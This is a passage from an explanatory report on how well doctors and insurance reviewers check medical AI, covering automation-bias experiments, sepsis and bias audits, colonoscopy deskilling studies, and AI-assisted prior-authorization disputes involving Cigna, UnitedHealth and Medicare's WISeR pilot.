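Radiologists can be misled in the same way. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

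| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. All of the groups did worse than the hypothetical reviewer in the earlier arithmetic, who corrected half of the AI's errors.

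The readings didn't affect real patients, and radiologists may take more care when their readings do. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of real products. It isn't clear which way that biases the result, but frequent errors give radiologists more reason to become suspicious, so they might find it even harder to catch a good tool's rare mistakes.

AI can also mislead readers when it fails to mark a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, give an example of how this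 could happen. During a busy session, a radiologist sees that the AI has marked nothing, quickly signs the report as negative, and misses a small mass with spiky edges. Most screening mammograms are normal, so readers usually see unmarked images.

In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how far experts shift towards the AI. They asked 28 trained experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 pieces of microscope images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. Both times, they did half of the images under time pressure.

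The AI improved the experts' overall performance. But it also led some of them to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one, at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other specialties had found rates between 6% and 11%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

Researchers often measure this kind of influence with the weight of advice:

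*w* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

Here *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. If a pathologist first estimates 40% tumour cells, the AI estimates 60% and her final estimate is 50%, then *w* = 10/20 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people typically move about 30% of the way towards outside advice, while general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI moved about 54% of the way.

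In their own experiment, a statistical model based on the same idea gave the AI's estimate almost as much influence as the pathologist's first estimate, and more when time was short. Roughly averaging the two is sensible if they are about equally good, but when the AI is far off, it moves the pathologist's final estimate a long way in the wrong direction. More experienced pathologists, and those who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the AI less.

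The 7% reversal rate and the mammography results measure different things, so the 7% does not necessarily reflect a milder effect. Rosbach and colleagues counted only cases in which an expert had been right alone and then changed her mind. The mammography radiologists had not recorded an opinion before they saw the suggestion.

### When the advice is mostly right

Experiments with planted errors can show how doctors react to bad advice, but not whether they perform better with AI overall. Doctors often do perform better with AI when they read images. Sánchez reviews a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they did not. The large breast screening trials also favour AI support.

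Early evidence on diagnosis from written cases was disappointing. In the GPT-4 trial mentioned earlier, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through up to six complex cases using conventional resources, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians had written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but they did not test these explanations.

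Sánchez also hypothesizes that an LLM's diagnosis is harder to check than a mark that software makes on a scan. A doctor can easily check the mark by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis proposed in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. A doctor who can't tell when the model is right has no good way to decide when to accept its answer over her own.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because some of the same researchers have since used the same cases with a better-designed system. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave GPT-4 a long set of instructions for working with a clinician, rather than training a new model. The clinician and the AI each analysed the case, and the AI then produced a table showing where they agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of each proposed diagnosis. The clinician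 could discuss the table with the AI before giving final answers.

The 70 physicians, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, followed one of two orders:

- **AI first:** the clinician read the AI's list of possible diagnoses and next steps before giving her own.
- **AI second:** the clinician answered with conventional resources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise her answers.

Clinicians averaged 85% with the AI first, 82% with the AI second, and 75% with conventional resources only. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points better, a statistically significant difference.

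The 75% baseline came from the answers the AI-second group gave before seeing the AI, so part of that group's improvement could come from seeing the case twice. A second look can't explain the AI-first group's score, since those clinicians saw each case only once. The baseline was also almost identical to the one in the earlier trial, which makes it more likely that the new workflow produced the gain.

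In Everett and colleagues' AI-second group, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after the clinician consulted the AI and fell in 8%. All but one of the falls were by a single point. The gains outweigh the losses if the errors corrected and the errors introduced are similar in severity, but the researchers did not estimate how many of the falls could have injured a patient.

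The order also affected the AI's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the researchers checked whether the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the AI had already received the clinician's answers, but in only 3% when the AI produced its list first. An AI that repeats the clinician's ideas is a poor second opinion, because the clinician may take the agreement as confirmation. Software could avoid this by completing the AI's analysis before it receives the clinician's answers, and showing the analysis only after the clinician has given those answers.

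Such a design would help oversight by keeping both views independent. A doctor who has already written down a diagnosis has something to compare with the AI's, and the hospital has a record of where they differed. Conti and colleagues describe a similar order in MASAI, a large Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, where readers looked at each mammogram before they saw the AI's marks. Putting the AI second took longer in the trial by Everett and colleagues, at about 11.5 minutes per case compared with 10.5 with the AI first, and the gap was wider among clinicians who followed the instructions. Committing first may also reduce accuracy somewhat when the AI is usually better than the doctor.

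The trial shows that doctors can benefit a good deal from an LLM if the workflow is well designed, which weakens one argument for autonomous AI. But it supports another, because the AI alone averaged 87%, slightly more than either group of clinicians, although the difference was not statistically significant. Nothing in the results suggests that clinicians using the AI did better than the AI alone. The researchers also did not plant any errors, so nobody knows how well either order would work with flawed advice like that in Qazi's trials. One of the senior authors, Eric Horvitz, is chief scientific officer of Microsoft, which has invested heavily in medical AI and in OpenAI.

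These trials of LLM advice all used written cases. A trial of an LLM with real patients gives a more reassuring picture of how doctors behave at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared specialists whose patients had used a chatbot called PreA to prepare for the visit with specialists whose patients had not used it. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the two groups' clinical notes apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in the history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans.

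The researchers take this as strong evidence that the doctors did not simply copy the AI's assessments. It is reasonable evidence against wholesale copying, but notes that look the same on average could still contain a few diagnoses that a doctor took from the chatbot without checking. The comparison also cannot show how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors caught.

### Failures that show only across many patients

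Some AI failures show up only across many patients, so even a careful clinician reviewing one patient at a time cannot see them. The best-documented case is Epic's sepsis model, whose false alarms nurses complained about. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone evaluated it independently. When University of Michigan researchers compared its predictions with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays, they found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

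The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. An AUC of 0.63 means there is a 63% chance that the model gave a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random scoring would give a 50% chance, and a perfect model 100%. An AUC of 0.63 does not mean that the model was right about 63% of patients.

The alerts staff see also depend on the score at which the hospital sets the alarm. At the threshold in the study, the model caught 33% of patients with sepsis and raised no alert for 83% of those without it. If 70 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, roughly the share the study's figures imply, the model would raise an alert for about 23 of them and miss the other 47. It would also raise about 158 false alerts, so only about one alert in eight would be correct.

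A nurse who answers these alerts learns that most are false, but that is true of many hospital alarms. She is much less likely to notice the 47 missed patients, because no alert prompts her to check them. When a doctor later diagnoses sepsis in one of them, it looks like a single difficult case. Nobody on the ward can see that the model misses two patients in three. Someone has to identify every patient who developed sepsis and count how many the model never flagged.

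The same is true of unfairness between groups. Sánchez reviews an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm used past health spending as a measure of how ill people were. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. The audit covered 49,618 patients. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

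An audit can estimate how many cases a model misses, compare its errors between groups of patients, and show whether it is getting worse over time. It can also lead to a correction for all patients, such as a new alert threshold, whereas a bedside reviewer can correct only one result at a time. But an audit needs reliable records of patient outcomes, which are harder to get once staff act on the model's alerts. If an alert leads to a patient getting antibiotics early enough to avoid sepsis, the alert may look false in the data.

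An audit also comes too late to help the patients whose cases it counts, so it can't replace the check at the bedside, but hospitals can audit that check too. Sánchez proposes studying how often clinicians disagree with the AI or override it as a possible safety indicator. Overrides could become rarer because the software has improved or because reviewers have stopped checking its output. A hospital could tell the difference by occasionally giving reviewers old cases in which it knows the AI was wrong.

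### Colonoscopy without AI after routine use

Catching errors also requires skill, and doctors may lose it if they rely on AI. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI can draw a box around a suspected growth on the screen. Researchers judge these doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

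Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced such a system in late 2021 and afterwards did some colonoscopies with AI and some without. The researchers compared the 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the change with 648 unaided ones from the three months after it. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average, according to Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

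Habit could explain the drop. Zhou mentions an earlier eye-tracking study, which found that endoscopists' gaze travelled less across the screen when AI was on. Endoscopists who are used to waiting for the AI's box may search less thoroughly when the AI is off.

But the study compared two periods, and other things changed between them. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas with or without AI. Osmani also doubts that someone with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may just have changed their habits.

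Zhou adds that the study did not report how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects how much they find. It is also unclear whether patients were chosen at random for colonoscopy without AI in the second period. The patients differed somewhat. For example, there were more men after the change, but this should have raised the detection rate because men have more adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas (the ones most likely to become cancer) found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

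The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* reports that the detection rate in colonoscopies with AI was 25.3%, lower than the same centres had achieved without AI a few months earlier. This suggests a wider cause than endoscopists losing skill when the AI was off, since the rate with AI should then have been at least as high as that earlier rate. Either the doctors were searching less carefully even with AI, or something else, such as the workload or the mix of patients, was lowering detection both with and without it.

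Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, says earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI. They compared AI-assisted colonoscopy with unaided colonoscopy, often by doctors who were using AI at the time, and that exposure may have made the doctors' unaided work worse.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) examined whether endoscopists gain or lose skill by using AI. It followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Norway's national registry uses this measure because it does not require a laboratory result.

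| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using the AI. This is the best evidence so far against lasting deskilling, but it doesn't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. Some of the less experienced doctors did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. They had also gained well over a year of practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

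Both studies may be right, because they measured different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after the AI is removed. That would reassure a hospital that drops its AI, but most hospitals intend to keep theirs, and their doctors would be in the same position as the Polish doctors whenever the system failed or missed something.

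*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, a three-year study in Yokohama by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, describes a hospital that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so doctors kept working both with and without it. Among 4,712 matched patients, the doctors' detection of adenomas without AI did not decline, and those who had been good at finding them remained so.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in the study found invasive cancer significantly more often in patients examined without AI than in those examined with it. They suggest that AI may draw attention to tiny growths and away from dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that the difference rests on 31 cancers against 16, and that these cancers averaged about 2 cm across. A doctor would be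 unlikely to overlook something that large because of a box around a small polyp. The team thinks unmeasured differences between the patients are a more likely cause, which seems right, but that possibility also weakens the study's evidence that doctors kept their skills.

Larger studies show that detection improves while the AI is on. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those that did not. Patients with access to working AI were therefore probably better off, even if some of their doctors had lost a little skill. Neither this study nor the smaller ones measured whether fewer people later died of bowel cancer.

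### Doctors who train with AI from the start

Unlike experienced doctors, trainees who rely on AI too early may never acquire the skill. A JAMA article warns of this "never-skilling", according to Skai.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). Never-skilling is harder to study than deskilling because trainees have no earlier performance to compare with. Researchers would have to follow similar doctors who trained with and without AI, then test both groups unaided.

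AI can make the problem harder to notice. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a 2026 meta-analysis of randomised trials by Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, found that trainees detect more adenomas when they have AI. Calafiore reports that an editorial on the veterans' study warns that trainees could also come to rely on the device, which would hide their weaknesses until someone took it away. The less experienced doctors in Norway found many more polyps with AI, and afterwards they were neither clearly better nor clearly worse than when they began. However, all of them had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, so the study provides little evidence about beginners.

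More than a third of advanced medical students in one study failed to identify wrong answers from an LLM, according to a review of medical teaching described by Medical Brief. Accurate answers may not teach students much either. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compares two studies of students. In one, students worked actively through cases with AI under supervision, as part of a real diagnostic workflow. In the other, which was more like a test, students gained nothing from expert-verified LLM answers. Ong and colleagues think that a fluent, ready-made answer can leave learners with shallower knowledge because they haven't had to work it out.

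Some teachers are therefore changing how students use AI instead of banning it. The review in Medical Brief recommends DEFT-AI, a method in which a supervisor asks students how they think the AI reached its answer and what its limits and biases might be. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then practised diagnosis in a web application with a chatbot. These exercises may make students more sceptical, but the physicians in Qazi's study still followed bad advice after 20 hours of training, which suggests that scepticism alone will not be enough.

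Hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgment, according to Diaz (2026) in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*. Banner Health, a US hospital system, puts every AI tool through a special review before it reaches trainees, Dyrda (2026) reports in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*. Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, told a conference that staff are already uncomfortable when the AI is unavailable, and that hospitals have to decide which skills doctors need to keep (Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*).

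Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, is less worried. Chehade told the same conference about an earlier fear that surgeons trained on keyhole and robotic operations would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, Chehade said, those surgeons can deal with many of these complications without opening the abdomen.

The comparison is fair for skills that better technology makes unnecessary, but not for the skill of checking the technology. If AI becomes reliable enough that doctors don't need to be able to diagnose without it, patients won't need a doctor to approve its diagnoses either. A hospital that still relies on that approval has to keep its doctors able to diagnose without AI, so that they can disagree with it.

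Colonoscopy units can already check whether their doctors keep their skill at working without AI. Zhou's unit at Stanford, which tried an AI system for three months and dropped it after seeing no clear benefit, regularly reports each endoscopist's detection rate and helps those whose rates are low. A hospital that uses AI could leave it off for a share of procedures, much as the Yokohama hospital equipped only half its rooms with AI, and track detection rates in those procedures. Those patients would give up any benefit the AI brings, so the hospital would have to decide how much unaided practice its doctors need.

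## Insurance approvals and review that exists on paper

A reviewer's skill helps patients only if she reads their records. For years, patients have accused American health insurers of having doctors sign software-prepared denials without reading the charts. Insurers say they do not use AI to deny prior authorization requests. KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026) cites a survey by state insurance regulators in which 84% of commercial insurers used AI tools.

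### From the request to the appeal

Suppose a 78-year-old man has severe back pain and his doctor recommends an epidural steroid injection, which delivers an anti-inflammatory drug near the nerves of the spine. The doctor's office first has to find out whether his insurer requires approval. Epic is rolling out a tool that immediately flags when approval is needed, according to Axios' *Insurer reviews get an automation boost* (2026). Staff then send the insurer the procedure and diagnosis codes, with supporting notes and scans.

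The insurer's software searches these documents for the facts that the coverage rules require. For the injection, those facts might include how long the pain has lasted, what else the man has tried and whether a scan shows a cause. If the software finds everything, it can approve the request at once. Otherwise the request goes to a clinician, who can approve it, ask for more documents or deny it. After a denial, his doctor can usually send more evidence, ask to speak to a doctor at the insurer (a "peer-to-peer" conversation) or appeal.

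In this arrangement, the AI can approve requests on its own, but a clinician reviews any request before the insurer denies it. This is sensible because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient in pain. However, the clinician sees only the requests that the software did not approve, and she may take the lack of approval as advice to deny. If she also has hundreds of cases to clear, her review can become a formality.

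The time a reviewer spends on each case is a rough test of whether she actually reviews it. Reading even a short record takes minutes, so if she averages a few seconds per case, she is not reading the records. A longer time proves less, because she could look at a chart for five minutes and still defer to the software.

Appeals correct some wrong denials, but few patients use them. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, 82% of people do not appeal a denial, and more than 75% of appeals succeed, according to *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (Howie, 2026). Out of 100 denials, then, patients appeal about 18 and win about 14. Appeals of the other 82 would probably succeed less often, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. But if a quarter of those 82 denials were wrong, about 20 more patients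 would have missed coverage they were due.

### Cigna's PxDx system

ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied through a system called PxDx.

PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", handled claims for payment, which usually arrive after the patient has had the test or treatment. It was simpler than most of what people now call AI. It compared the procedure on a claim with the diagnoses for which Cigna's policy covered that procedure. If the policy covered a vitamin test for bone disease, for example, but the doctor had entered the code for tiredness, PxDx would send the claim to one of Cigna's medical directors, who could sign the denial.

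Patients sued Cigna in California. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarise their case, the patients say that Cigna's doctors rubber-stamped denials in batches, although Cigna had promised that physicians would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says PxDx sped up approval of covered services, and that medical directors considered the procedure, diagnosis code and coverage policy before approving a denial. It adds that they would reverse a denial on appeal if given evidence that the patient needed the service.

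Cigna also points out that ProPublica described PxDx as a cheap way to find claims the company "had a right to deny". The court dismissed the patients' main claim, which was for the benefits themselves. According to Cigna, this was because the patients could not point to anything in their plans that required coverage or ruled out a system like PxDx. The court let them proceed with claims that Cigna breached its duty to act in its members' interests and broke California's unfair competition law.

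Both sides could be partly right. A few seconds may be enough to confirm that a code is not on a list, and many of the denials may have followed the policy correctly. But a clerk could do that check. A doctor's review adds something only when the codes don't capture what a patient needs, and the doctor has to open the chart to find that out.

The courts have not settled how long Cigna's doctors spent on reviews. In an August 2026 *Joint Stipulation*, the two sides reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed that written arguments on whether the case can proceed as a class action finish in March 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

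### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing facility. The families of two Medicare Advantage members who had died sued in 2023, alleging that the tool overrode physicians' decisions, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Measuring the time spent on each case would not reveal such a problem.

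That year, the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the tool's predictions. Under such a target, an employee who studied a patient's record carefully would still have little freedom to disagree with the tool. UnitedHealth has said that it uses the tool to help plan care, not to make coverage decisions. It says those decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

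A judge held that federal Medicare law overrides several of the families' state-law claims, but allowed them to argue that UnitedHealth had broken the terms of its own plans. In March 2026, a magistrate judge granted, at least in part, six of the families' seven categories of document requests. The court's September *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 14 October to disclose their experts, so the court was not yet close to deciding whether physicians' review was real.

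A June 2026 report by a federal inspector general found that Medicare Advantage insurers overturned nearly all the denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities that patients appealed. The health policy researcher Miranda Yaver links to the report in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (2026). The finding covers insurers in general and does not show whether AI caused the original denials.

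### How Medicare's WISeR pilot works

Traditional Medicare, the government-run insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, has rarely used prior authorization. The Congressional Research Service cites 0.01 decisions per member in 2023, compared with 1.8 in Medicare Advantage. On 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

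The pilot began with 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, including epidural injections, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes had risen nearly 700% in two years, according to KFF Health News. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS centre in charge of the pilot, acknowledged that only a small percentage of providers commit waste, fraud or abuse.

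A private technology company handles the reviews in each state. The Government Accountability Office's legal decision *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) describes the process. A doctor can request approval in advance, or can treat the patient first and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The regular Medicare contractor then generally follows the company's decision when it pays or denies the claim, and a denial can be appealed through Medicare's usual process.

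CMS requires a human clinician to review every denial. Virtix Health, the company in Washington, told the Seattle Times that its AI can only approve requests and that "every non-affirmation involves a board-certified physician" (Fu, *New Medicare program using AI leaves WA patients in pain*).

Medicare pays its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews, but CMS pays the WISeR companies a share of what Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the pilot, puts that share at up to 20%. Fu reports that Medicare pays an average of $380 for one patient's type of epidural injection when it is given outside a hospital. At 20%, the company would earn $76 if it denied that injection and the denial stood, and nothing if it approved it.

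CMS also pays less to companies with poor quality scores, which measure the speed and accuracy of their decisions. But EFF found that a low score reduces payments by only 5–10%, which would still leave the company at least $68 in this example. The company earns nothing from a denial that a patient overturns on appeal, which is a stronger safeguard but depends on patients appealing.

The health economists Mackleby and Marr defend paying the companies a fixed percentage. They argue that this lets Medicare see what it is paying and keeps it from paying out more than it saves. That protects Medicare's budget but not patients from wrongful denials.

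### Denials and delays

EFF reports that two of the six companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Virtix, one of them, denied more than it approved. In Texas, by contrast, Cohere Health approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

If those two figures describe the same requests, physicians later approved 22 of every 38 that Cohere did not approve at first. Some of those approvals may have followed new documents rather than a second opinion on the old ones, but a review that changes so many results is more than a formality.

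EFF's account of the records gives waiting times for decisions, but not the time clinicians spent on each case. That time affects how many reviewers a company needs. At ten minutes each, 20,000 denials would take about 3,300 hours, enough work for six or seven full-time reviewers over three months. At the 1.2 seconds per case alleged against Cigna, one person could finish them in less than seven hours. CMS could learn a good deal by asking how many clinicians each company employs.

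In October 2026, EFF's lawsuit led to the release of warning letters that CMS had sent to four of the companies between January and March. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes the letters and the companies' replies.

| Company | What CMS complained about | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 459 cases still had no decision letter, some after 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes |
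| Zyter (Arizona) | It had sent no decision letters to patients or providers | Said it had joined late and that the technical faults did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix (Washington) | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | No written reply in the release |
| Innovaccer (Ohio) | Its online portal was still not working after a month's extension | No written reply in the release |

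Virtix told the Seattle Times that an unexpectedly high number of requests had caused the early delays. CMS later ordered Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour limit on decisions, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). In the longest delay EFF mentions, a request went unanswered for 83 days.

Innovaccer had warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS kept the start date, so the company said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. That would have prevented wrongful denials, but also any real review. Doctors in Ohio still complained of waiting weeks for the tracking number they needed to go ahead.

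### Faults of the AI, the payments and the launch

Many of the documented failures came from a rushed launch. CMS started the pilot about six months after announcing it, before some companies had working portals or could send letters reliably. Both problems were separate from the AI that reads medical records, so the companies could fix them without changing it.

The payment design would remain a problem even if everything else worked, because a company would still earn more by denying a request than by approving it. But payment alone does not easily explain the high denial rate in Washington, since CMS pays Cohere under the same model and Cohere eventually approved most requests in Texas. The two companies may have received different kinds of requests or read the coverage rules differently.

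There is much less evidence about the AI itself. KFF Health News reports that James Webb, a radiologist in Oklahoma, documented four times that a patient had no numbness, yet received a denial that cited numbness. A doctor in Arizona requested a neck injection for a patient and received a denial about the middle of the back. Doctors suspect the AI invented or garbled these details. The chief executive of Humata Health, the company in Oklahoma, said he had not heard of such errors.

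A hurried person could make the same mistakes as an AI. In either case, the clinician who was supposed to review the denial missed an error they would have found by reading the chart. These cases are therefore better evidence of poor review than of poor AI, though a few anecdotes cannot show how common either is.

Researchers would need to compare the AI's output with the clinicians' decisions and with an independent reading of the same records to judge the AI separately. CMS's action against Virtix concerned late decisions, not the AI's accuracy. The 72-hour limit could make review worse by encouraging a company with a backlog to spend less time on each case.

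### What happened to patients and hospital staff

Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a study that compared the pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer epidural steroid injections than the researchers expected, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The gap was widest in the first three months and then narrowed.

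The lead author, Hannah Neprash, said the researchers could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The drop could include unnecessary procedures that doctors stopped requesting, useful ones that the companies denied, and some that patients were still waiting for. CMS's letters do not resolve this question either, because they do not report what happened to individual patients.

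Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mail carrier in Washington, could not drive or leave the house because of back pain. Virtix denied the injection his doctor had requested, then approved it more than seven weeks after the initial application, and he could walk again afterwards. His story appears in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a report by the office of Senator Maria Cantwell, who wants to end the pilot. It is a persuasive example of harm from delay, but her office had reason to choose a striking case.

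The report also includes a survey of 16 Washington hospitals by the state's hospital association. Procedures that patients used to get in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks. The hospitals said they had added staff and were spending more hours on prior authorization. Some of the extra work came from Virtix's portal, which let only the employee who submitted a request follow it up. If that employee was off sick, colleagues could not see the request's progress.

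Automation at the reviewing company therefore created work at the hospitals, whereas Montefiore cut the nurses who argued its cases with insurers. The survey does not give the number of new posts, and hospitals that oppose the pilot have an interest in emphasising its costs. But an increase in work is plausible, because doctors' offices have to prepare and track requests that traditional Medicare did not previously require. Medicare also has to pay its regular contractors to handle any extra appeals, which reduces its savings.

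### The pilot in Congress

On 12 May 2026, GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the notice creating WISeR to Congress before it took effect. GAO found that the notice imposed new requirements on doctors and could affect whether Medicare paid their claims, and rejected the argument by CMS's parent department that it was only guidance. GAO did not assess how well the AI or the clinicians reviewed requests.

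The finding helped opponents bring a repeal resolution to the Senate, where a motion to take it up failed 46–50 in July. In June, the House Appropriations Committee had approved an amendment to bar federal spending on the pilot, but the spending bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a stopgap law that left WISeR running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents may try to add the ban to the next spending bill. Hanson notes that Democrats, who have led the opposition, take control of both chambers on 3 January.

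### What SB 1120 and similar laws can detect

California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, bars health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on the grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Insurers also may not use AI that bases its output solely on data about groups of patients, so an insurer could not end someone's care just because similar patients usually recover in 17 days.

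Arizona law requires a medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity, using independent judgement. Texas law bars automated systems from making such denials even in part, and lets the state's insurance commissioner inspect how companies use them. State laws like these generally do not apply to Medicare or to employers that insure their own workers, so they would not govern WISeR, where the requirement for a clinician comes from CMS.

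The lawsuit against Cigna shows how hard it is to enforce such a requirement. The patients rely partly on a California rule, older than SB 1120, that physicians must decide medical necessity. Cigna responds that physicians did sign the denials. SB 1120 makes the duty clearer by listing what a reviewer must consider. But it sets no minimum review time and does not require insurers to publish how long reviews take, so a regulator who sees only a signature cannot tell whether the physician read the chart.

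The law lets California's regulators inspect an insurer's AI tools, and computer logs could show whether reviewers opened the records and for how long. Regulators could also check how often reviewers approve requests that the software did not, though a low rate would be as ambiguous as a low override rate in a hospital. A minimum review time would be easy to write into law, but a reviewer could meet it by leaving a chart open.

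A better test would be for independent doctors to reread a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. They could find out how many were wrong and whether the original reviewer missed something in the record.

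## How much staff time AI saves in imaging and note-writing

Any serious check of an AI's work takes up doctors' time. Hospitals buy AI partly because they expect it to save more time than the checking takes. Researchers have tested this expectation most thoroughly in breast screening, where AI can take over some of the radiologists' readings, and in note-writing with ambient scribes.

### How the MASAI trial reduced double reading

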